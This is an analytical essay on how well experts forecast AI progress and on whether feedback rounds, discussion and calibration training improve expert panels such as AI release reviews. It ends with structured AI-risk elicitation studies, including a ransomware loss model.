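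In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Similarly, Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts she made in mid-January 2026 felt much too conservative a month later.

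An event that happens early doesn't always show that a forecast was wrong. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of these famous open problems in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A 60% forecast favoured the outcome that occurred, but if that probability had been spread evenly over 15 years, only 4 percentage points of it would have fallen in the first year.

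### How much AI speeds up work

People can misjudge how much AI helps their own work. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, but the programmers believed AI was making them faster. This trial is one reason METR later gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey.

METR calls that result a snapshot of early-2025 AI, and its later evidence points to real gains. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 1.3 estimate is for roughly the period in which the trial found a slowdown. People may still overestimate how much the older tools helped, although the survey asked about value rather than speed and its respondents weren't the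 programmers in the trial. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the trial in mind.

Working inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

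Hardly anyone seems to have forecast how much AI is now speeding up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is speeding it up by a factor of 1.7. Forecasts they had published less than three months earlier gave a speed-up that large by November a chance of less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The closest thing here to a direct check on a developer's own risk judgement is METR's conclusion that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

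This check is less clean than the laboratory trial because METR's estimate is an expert judgement that rests largely on redacted evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. If the true figure is near 1.3, Greenblatt's forecast was about right.

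The new estimate also changes how Anthropic's staff look as judges of their own speed. In informal polls in October they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called the polls very weak evidence, and after the programmer trial it would be natural to dismiss them. But Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a speed-up of roughly that size, for the following reasons:

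1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, methods improve with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
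3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the required figure to around 10.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because squaring a number magnifies any error in it. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that better methods account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress. If so, and before allowing for the easy ideas, labour would have to speed up only 2.1 to 2.6 times to accelerate overall progress by a factor of 1.3, but 16 to 25 times to accelerate it by a factor of 3. METR's range is wide enough to include almost any answer the staff might have given.

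Outsiders had been arguing about such claims for months. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of the staff very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagreed. Both could have been right at the time, because a speed-up between twofold and fourfold is consistent with both, and the models have improved since.

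### Is there a pattern?

These cases suggest that experts underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical usefulness. The best evidence is o3, which matched a top team of virologists on the written test and was also one of the models available to the beginners in the laboratory. A test provides a well-formed question, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between week 2 and week 8, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

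The pattern has exceptions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted a higher score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, for the middle of that year than any model had reached by December. Most forecasters, including some of the people who wrote that scenario, then underestimated the acceleration of 2026, which is also a form of practical help.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate AI's help may depend more on the date of the model than on whether the work is physical or done on a computer. The programmers in METR's trial worked on computers and still overestimated the help they got. Both overestimates involve models from the first eight months of 2025, while the underestimate involves much stronger models used by people who build them for a living. A new laboratory trial with current models would help to separate these explanations.

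No group of forecasters was the most accurate throughout. Superforecasters were the most accurate about the laboratory trial and the least accurate about AI's test scores in the XPT. In both cases they expected less from AI than the experts did, which could explain both results, since low expectations help when a new tool disappoints but lead to underestimates when progress is fast. Superforecasters may no longer expect less than experts do. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

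Some of the underestimates are understandable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. People forecasting in 2022 could hardly have known about them, but the panel members of late 2025 could have, and their forecasts were still too low.

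Publicity probably also exaggerates the pattern, because a benchmark beaten four years early gets more coverage than one beaten on schedule. The XPT is less affected by this, since its organisers scored every question that had an answer. Its participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate all technical progress, and the direction of their errors may depend partly on whether something physical has to be built.

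### Which mistakes make a release review too lax

In a release review, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, but overestimating what people can do *without* the model can also make the review too lax.

| Mistake | Case | Likely effect on a release review |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting an ability years too late | The virology test | Too lax: the safeguards aren't ready in time |
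| Underestimating how much AI speeds up research | Forecasts for 2026 | Too lax: the next model arrives sooner than planned |
| Overestimating how far AI helps beginners | The laboratory trial, probably | Too strict: the company restricts help that adds little danger |
| Overestimating what beginners can do without AI | The virologists' 30% | Too lax: the model seems to add little |

A reviewer can underestimate how much a model helps by overestimating what people can do without it. Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete some dangerous task with the internet alone and that a new model raises this to 15%, tripling the number who can do it. A reviewer who wrongly believes that 30% could already do it, and who expects the model to add the same ten percentage points, will predict a rise from 30% to 40% and may call the difference modest. To catch this error, a company would have to ask its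 reviewers for both success rates, because a single rating of how much the model helps would not reveal it.

Excessive strictness also does harm, because the biology help that a cautious company blocks would mostly go to legitimate researchers. A test score alone is a poor reason to block it, as the beginners' results with o3 suggest. But it would be just as wrong to use the 2025 trial to clear a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because newer models make fewer errors in this kind of work and people are getting better at using them. A reviewer who remembers only that AI made no difference in the laboratory would be anchored on results from models that are now more than a year old.

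## Experiments on whether feedback rounds improve calibration

The forecasters in the laboratory study received the true results and their colleagues' forecasts together, but other researchers have tested different kinds of feedback separately. Seeing other people's numbers tends to bring estimates closer together, but it only sometimes improves accuracy. Discussing the reasons behind the numbers seems to help accuracy more. Being scored on practice questions can help people correct ranges that are too narrow, while only learning how events turned out helps little.

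### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

A feedback round can change how much experts disagree, how close their central estimate is to the truth, and how often their ranges contain the truth. A panel can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

Suppose five reviewers each give a best estimate and an 80% range for the number of serious ways past a model's safeguards that outside testers will find in three months. The organiser then shows everyone the five best estimates, which average 15, and the reviewers answer again. The testers end up finding 30.

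| Reviewer | First estimate and range | Contains 30? | Second estimate and range | Contains 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (2 to 12) | No | 11 (7 to 16) | No |
| B | 10 (5 to 20) | No | 13 (8 to 19) | No |
| C | 15 (8 to 35) | Yes | 15 (9 to 23) | No |
| D | 18 (10 to 40) | Yes | 17 (10 to 26) | No |
| E | 27 (15 to 60) | Yes | 19 (12 to 32) | Yes |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 22 to 8, and the average width of the ranges falls from about 25 to 14, so the panel looks more united and more precise. But its average estimate is still 15, half the true number, and only one range in five now contains the true number, down from three in five.

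The reviewers' response was reasonable, since moving towards four colleagues and feeling surer afterwards is sensible if those colleagues have independent evidence. Here the colleagues shared a mistake, perhaps because they had all read test results that missed the same kind of attack. The feedback round also removed most of the benefit of averaging the experts' distributions.

Individual reviewers can even appear to improve when the group has learned nothing, because of a simple identity:

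average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

The average squared error is 225 + 55.6 = 280.6 in the first round and 225 + 8 = 233 in the second. It fell only because the reviewers' estimates moved closer together. Researchers who measure only individual errors can therefore mistake agreement for learning.

### Seeing other people's estimates

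Other people's estimates can be useful evidence. Someone whose estimate is ten times everyone else's may have misread the question, and someone who knows little about the subject can borrow from those who know more. But people may also copy an estimate without knowing whether any evidence or reasoning supports it.

The best-known warning about feedback rounds is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In the experiment, 144 people answered factual questions five times each. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw all the answers, and a control group saw neither. Those who saw other people's answers drew closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become correspondingly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, and people became more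 confident. Much the same happened to the five reviewers.

Farrell (2011) replied, in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that individual participants did become more accurate. The identity above shows how both sides can be right. Which result matters more depends on how an organisation uses the estimates. If a company relies on one person's estimate, it should want that person to have seen other people's. If it combines everyone's estimates, it gains little from having them converge first and loses the information in their disagreement.

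Later work suggests that the effect depends on who influences whom. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that group estimates became more accurate when everyone had about equal influence. People whose answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more, which moved the average closer to it. When one person at the centre of the network had much more influence than the rest, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse. A release panel that includes the head of the department may resemble this centralised network unless the estimates are anonymous.

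Delphi, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary, has a fairly good record on accuracy. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than the combined answers of people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts concern the accuracy of estimates, so they don't show whether anyone's ranges became better calibrated.

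Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that critical reviews of Delphi found cases where people converged without becoming more accurate. They think it increasingly likely that real improvement requires experts to see one another's reasoning as well as their numbers.

The largest randomised test of whether feedback rounds improve calibration comes from the Good Judgment tournaments, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a project sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of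 up to 25. Within each of these arrangements, they also randomly chose who received training.

The table gives that year's average Brier scores for questions open at least a month. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues count both possible outcomes of a yes-or-no question, so their scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

| Arrangement | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
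|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped overall, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But for untrained people the gain in this table is only 0.01 or 0.02. Teams did considerably better, at least after the first week.

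People also seem to use other people's numbers sensibly in simpler tasks. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people estimated the calories in 20 foods. After they saw five other people's answers, their average error fell from 91 calories to 76. This improvement in individual estimates can't by itself show whether the combined estimate of a whole group would have improved.

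### Discussing reasons

Discussion can reveal why people disagree, which may give the group a reason to move towards one person's estimate rather than the middle.

The Good Judgment teams are good evidence that working together improves accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that teams beat individuals in both years and that teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. People who commented more were also somewhat more accurate, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.2, and keen forecasters may simply comment more.

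Some of the teams' advantage may not carry over to a release review. Team members could share news articles while a question was open, and in the first year their advantage over people working alone was much larger in the last week than in the first. Reviewers who have all read the same test results have less new information to share. But in the second year, untrained team members were already well ahead in the first week, with a score of 0.38 against 0.46, so news shared later can't explain the whole advantage. Team members also received extra instruction in how to explain forecasts and criticise them constructively, so the experiment tested the combined effect of discussion and this instruction.

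A team in the same tournament used IDEA, a method in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. Hanea and colleagues analysed the team's results, which cover 150 people, in groups of about ten, and 155 questions over four years. Most of the people whose scores changed after the discussion became more accurate, and they also gave narrower ranges.

The IDEA results have no control group that answered twice without discussion, as Hanea and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion could therefore come from making a second attempt. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* summarises work by Herzog and Hertwig, who asked people to consider why their first estimate might be wrong and then estimate again. The average of a person's two estimates was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the first, compared with 7 points for averaging two different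 people's estimates.

The narrower ranges in the IDEA results are harder to interpret than the accuracy scores. The questions were about one-off events, such as whether Turkey would release a particular prisoner by a certain date. Each range surrounded a person's estimate of the event's probability. No one ever learns the true probability of such an event, so it's impossible to count how many ranges contained it. Among people who had answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower ranges weren't reliably more accurate or better calibrated.

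Hanea and colleagues also found a hint that accuracy and confidence rose for different reasons. People who commented and shared more information had better accuracy scores, but their activity wasn't clearly related to the width of their ranges. The researchers suspect that people became more confident because they saw other members' ranges, whether or not they took much part in the discussion. If so, a panel could share reasons without circulating everyone's ranges, which would keep the benefit of discussing evidence and avoid some of the false confidence, but none of these experiments tested that approach.

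Discussion can also make ranges wider. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, experts assessed threats to bays in New Zealand before and after a workshop. Their answers became more consistent, but their ranges were wider. The researchers take this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence, which is plausible, though comparing widths can't confirm it.

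New information from outside the group may have a similar effect. In a pilot described in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021), forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Release reviewers may know a model well but know much less about the people who might misuse it, so they could receive a similar briefing on how attackers work. Making reviewers less certain would probably be an improvement, but the pilot doesn't show how well the forecasters' wider ranges matched what happened.

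The aim of the discussion seems to matter a lot. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes an experiment by Postmes and colleagues in which groups could identify the best candidate for a job only by sharing what different members knew. Beforehand, some groups practised reaching agreement by designing a poster together, while others practised criticism by debating a new tax law. Before the discussion, 11% of members in both kinds of group picked the right candidate. Afterwards, 67% did in the groups that had practised criticism, compared with 22% in those that had practised agreement.

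A release panel resembles those groups in that its members may have run different tests and noticed different problems. The chair may learn more by opening the meeting by asking each member what the others have missed than by asking whether everyone is comfortable with the draft rating.

Discussion also gives influence to people who sound sure of themselves. The same review cites a study by Silver and colleagues of 211 teams and 969 discussions, in which discussion made groups more accurate only when their more accurate members were already the more confident ones. If the most confident person is wrong, discussion can spread the error, which is a good reason to work on calibration beforehand.

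### Scores on practice questions

In calibration training, people answer many questions with known answers, say how sure they are of each one, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who learns that they were right only 65% of the time when they said 80% can start saying 65% when they feel that sure, without knowing any more about the subject.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each one. People learned a lot, but almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second experiment with only three sessions. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training.

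*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* describes a similar jump. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback about calibration reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. The improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions. This makes sense if people are mostly learning to adjust the numbers they attach to a feeling. It also means a busy company could get most of the benefit from a short course.

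Business and engineering experts could certainly use the correction. Brown (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*, combined five studies covering 17 sets of survey results and about 21,000 predictions. In every set, the experts' ranges contained the truth less often than they should have:

| Confidence the organisers asked for | Share of ranges that contained the truth |
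|---|---|
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 100% | 36% |

The rows come from different people answering different questions, so the drop between 90% and 95% doesn't mean asking for more confidence makes ranges worse. The 80% row, for example, comes entirely from finance chiefs predicting the stock market.

One of the five studies, by Goldenson and Stoddard, also tested feedback. Graduate students with industry experience estimated the size of software projects and the work they required, giving ranges that were supposed to contain the true value every time. In the first round, 10% of the participants managed this. The figure rose to 50% after the organisers told them they were overconfident, and to 70% after another round of feedback.

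Brown concludes that simply making experts aware of their overconfidence improves their ranges. The improvement is large, but without an information score like the Classical Model's, it's unclear how much of it came from people giving very wide ranges. After two rounds of feedback, 30% of participants still missed the true value with ranges they had supposedly been certain about.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. Each test had 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities, and the analysts rated their confidence in each answer. Each test also had 20 questions that asked for a range the analysts were 90% sure contained a city's population.

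Besides giving feedback on practice tests, the course taught two techniques for checking one's confidence:

- **The equivalent bet.** Someone who says they are 80% sure imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence. If they prefer to bet on their answer, they should raise it.
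- **The premortem.** People assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and then change the answer or their confidence if necessary.

The published averages imply that the analysts' 90% ranges contained the truth less than half the time before the course and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time after it. On the true-or-false questions, however, the analysts started out underconfident, and the course made them more so.

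After the course in Kelly and Mandel's study, analysts' ranges were still too narrow, while their true-or-false answers had become too hesitant. These opposite errors offset each other when the two tasks are averaged, so the fall in average overconfidence from 21 percentage points to 1 makes the course look more effective than it was. The analysts who improved most on one task also weren't the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less confident, rather than to recognise when they should be.

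Lowering everyone's confidence is less of a problem if everyone who takes the course is overconfident, but people whose judgements have consequences for them may not be. An earlier analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, cited by Kelly and Mandel, found that analysts were underconfident, and related work found that this was strongest where analysts were likely to be held to account. Release reviewers may hedge for the same reason, or they may be overconfident because they want to launch. A company should test whether its reviewers are overconfident or underconfident before paying for a course that pushes them all in the same direction.

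Training reviewers to be less confident can also greatly raise their estimates of rare dangers. A reviewer who puts the chance of serious harm at 1% is 99% confident that it won't happen. If training lowers that confidence to 90%, the risk estimate rises tenfold, to 10%. This might be the right correction, but practice on questions about city populations is weak evidence for it.

The Good Judgment tournaments tested a probability training module that took about 45 minutes and didn't itself involve scores. It taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. People who received it were more accurate in both years, and Mellers and colleagues report that their calibration improved too. All forecasters, trained or not, could see their own accuracy scores during the tournament, so the experiment doesn't show what the scores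 added.

Experts can also check one another's ranges. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes unpublished experiments by Lyon and colleagues in which 111 people judged how likely their own ranges were to contain the truth, then did the same for somebody else's. They were about 7 percentage points less overconfident about the other person's range. Checking a colleague's range takes only a few minutes and doesn't require the true answers.

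### Learning the true outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, so finding out what happened may not be enough to improve people's calibration. Weather forecasters, however, learn whether it rained and are well calibrated.

The experiment with four sessions of 55 forecasts also tested this kind of feedback. Participants who learned only the outcomes improved very little, while those who received a summary of their calibration clearly improved. Both groups had much the same information, but those who learned only the outcomes would have had to calculate their calibration themselves.

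Detecting overconfidence can take dozens of answers. If the answers someone gives at 80% confidence are right 65% of the time, it takes about 60 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A practice session can supply that many in an afternoon, but a release reviewer who learns the results of a few judgements each year might never notice the pattern.

Other studies have found mixed results on how much learning the outcomes helps. Kelly and Mandel cite several in which learning the answers did improve calibration, including one by Du and colleagues in which adding a performance summary didn't help further. They also cite work in which people overcorrected and became underconfident, or decided that they had known the answer all along. The results may depend on whether the questions are similar enough for people to see a pattern, which is unlikely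 with a series of different AI models.

A large analysis by Kluger and DeNisi of feedback on many kinds of performance found that it helped on average but made performance worse in more than a third of cases. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* warns against judging people mainly by outcomes, because they may start trying to please whoever is evaluating them. Employees should probably see their calibration scores, but putting those scores in their annual reviews would be a mistake.

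### Do the gains last and carry over?

The best evidence that gains last comes from the tournaments. Forecasters took the 45-minute training at the start of each forecasting year, and it improved average accuracy over the following seven to ten months. They could review the material at any time and were forecasting regularly, so this doesn't show that the gains would last a year without practice.

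Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a smaller study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly improved their calibration and accuracy. The researchers found this by matching similar students, which gives weaker evidence than directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

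Kelly and Mandel's results provide almost no evidence on whether the improvement lasts, because most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course. They provide some evidence on whether it carries over to other tasks. The practice questions covered general knowledge and the tests covered city populations, so the improvement in ranges carried over to a new subject. It didn't carry over from ranges to true-or-false questions, even though both were about the same cities.

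Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a similar limit, as their training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. Practice should therefore use the same kind of answer as the real task. Reviewers who have to give the probability that a safeguard will fail should practise giving probabilities, and a course on giving ranges may not help them much.

*Developing expert political judgment* points out that many older experiments also relied heavily on students who had little reason to care about the task, and often tested them only once. Busy professionals might learn less because they have less time, or more because the answers matter to them. The intelligence analysts are a closer match for release reviewers than students are, but their answers had no consequences either.

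### What a release review could do within weeks

A company with a few weeks before a release could use most of these methods. It would not have time to wait for the true outcomes, but test results that arrive during the review could replace them for practice.

The experiments suggest a sensible order:

1. Reviewers spend an hour or two on scored practice questions, in the same format as the estimates they will have to give.
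2. They read the test results and write down private estimates with reasons.
3. They discuss the reasons, with the explicit aim of finding mistakes and missing evidence.
4. They make new private estimates, and somebody keeps both sets.

Calibration practice comes before discussion because discussion helps most when confidence is already a fair guide to accuracy. The practice needn't take long, since a person can answer hundreds of questions in a few hours, according to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. The same account describes a training webinar in which two newcomers began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions. Two people's results on one short set are weak evidence because they could be due to luck.

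None of the experiments described here took place in a release review. Hanea and colleagues wrote in their 2021 survey of structured expert elicitation that even in that field, formal tests of training and feedback were limited to some studies of undergraduates. The closest things to feedback rounds in AI companies have been METR's exchanges with Anthropic over draft reports and Anthropic's follow-up with five of its survey respondents. Both changed what people wrote or answered, but neither produced probabilities from before and after the feedback that could be scored.

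A company could test the effect of discussion on its own reviewers with fairly little effort. Before a round of model tests, each reviewer would give a best estimate and an 80% range for, say, 40 results. Reviewers would then discuss 20 of these, chosen at random, and reconsider the other 20 alone, before giving second estimates for all 40. The 20 reconsidered alone would serve as the control group that the IDEA results lacked.

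Once it had the test results, the company could compare the two sets of questions on the spread of the estimates, the error of the group's average, and the share of ranges that contained the true result. If discussion reduced the spread but not the error, and fewer ranges contained the true result, the company would know not to treat its panel's agreement as reassurance. Forty results from one model are too closely related to be conclusive, so the company would have to repeat the exercise over several releases. Each repetition would add only a few hours to a review.

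## Human and simulated panels on AI risk

Several groups have used structured elicitation to estimate AI risks, though not as part of a release review. Their panels range from nine cybersecurity specialists to 272 experts from many fields. On some panels, language models simulate all the experts.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

Most safety tests measure what a model can do, and somebody then has to guess how much harm would follow. The method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 replaces that one guess with many smaller ones. It has six steps:

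1. Choose a few concrete scenarios, such as a particular kind of cyberattack.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate every parameter for a world without useful AI.
4. Match each parameter to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how the parameter would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
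6. Multiply the parameters to get an expected yearly loss.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The starting estimate, without AI, was:

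10 gangs × 200 attacks a year each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is also a product of probabilities. For example, the modellers gave a gang that already controlled one machine a 65% chance of spreading through the network, then a 90% chance of collecting the data it wanted. The $0.8 million combines $650,000 in recovery costs with an average ransom of $165,000 per victim, because about 30% of victims pay, at about $550,000 each. The modellers could roughly check the ransom part against data. If every ransomware gang earned as much per member as these ten, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year, and one published estimate for 2024 was $813 million.

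No such data exist for step 5. The experts saw a benchmark task and assumed it was the hardest one that a model could solve more than nine times in ten. They then estimated the parameter using IDEA, with private estimates before and after a discussion. There were ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. Some benchmarks were a poor match for their parameters. For ransom negotiations, the modellers used a set of hacking puzzles, and many experts found it hard to say what solving those puzzles implied about a model's ability to bargain. The biosecurity panel in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* answered similar if-then questions.

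To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Using only one expert per run can change the result substantially. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double all four main factors and another thinks it will change nothing. The first implies 16 times the loss and the second implies no increase, for an average of 8.5. If the computer mixed the two experts' answers within a run, the average would be 1.5⁴, or about 5. The method therefore gives full weight to an expert who is worried about everything, as a plain average would.

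### One parameter: the number of gangs

The modellers estimated that without AI, 10 of the roughly 200 gangs with the necessary skill would attack smaller companies. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which later repeated the exercise with language models, summarises the nine human experts' estimates of the number with AI. In the first round, their average estimate was 22 gangs with the weakest AI and 52 with the strongest. In the second round, the median for the strongest AI was 30. An average so far above the median usually means that a few people gave very high numbers, although some of the experts may also have lowered theirs after the discussion.

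With everything else unchanged, 30 gangs would cause losses of about $310 million a year and 52 would cause about $530 million.

The experts disagreed about what keeps criminals out of ransomware. Some argued that the main barrier is being accepted by one of the groups that supply it, rather than technical skill. One of these groups, LockBit, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code that is freely available, but victims may not pay a gang they have never heard of. Another argument was that AI could raise the number without any newcomers, because more of the 200 existing gangs might turn to smaller companies. Two experts who agreed about what AI can do could still give very different answers if only one counted these gangs.

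In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers acknowledges that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. The modeller adds that the models treat all parameters as independent, although more gangs would presumably join in if attacks became more profitable. The modellers left out links between parameters because experts would have had to estimate those too.

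Across the study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as numbers of gangs and attacks, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became stronger. One expert gave a figure only a third as large as the estimate without AI, possibly because they overlooked that estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions, which seems right. They hope publishing the numbers will help people see exactly where they disagree, and the argument about gangs is a good example.

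### Too few experts and no answers to check

The modellers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The work requires knowledge of both AI and cyberattacks, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time effort. A company that needed dozens of scenarios before a launch could not get them this way.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and describes wider difficulties. Specialists struggle to give well-calibrated estimates. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system used in many different settings. The European code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by companies without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the term means. Several of them work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the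 cyber models, so these doubts come partly from the method's own supporters.

The lack of known answers is the harder problem, but some predictions can be checked. In their account of the method, Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. They also point out that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws. The median human expert expected attacks per gang to double, from 200 a year to 400. Security companies that track gangs should be able to see a change that large, but would find it difficult to show that AI had caused it, since defences, policing and AI models would all be changing at once. If AI solved the whole benchmark and the number of attacks stayed flat, the ransomware model would clearly need revising.

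### The ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a much larger panel and a much broader question. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three Delphi rounds on 24 risks, from false information to AI-assisted weapons. They divided their probability among five levels of severity for the next five years, gave reasons, saw other people's responses and could revise their own.

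The top level, catastrophe, meant roughly more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. One of the five was the concentration of power. An expert quoted on MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* page explains that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, and that technical measures alone can't easily change this.

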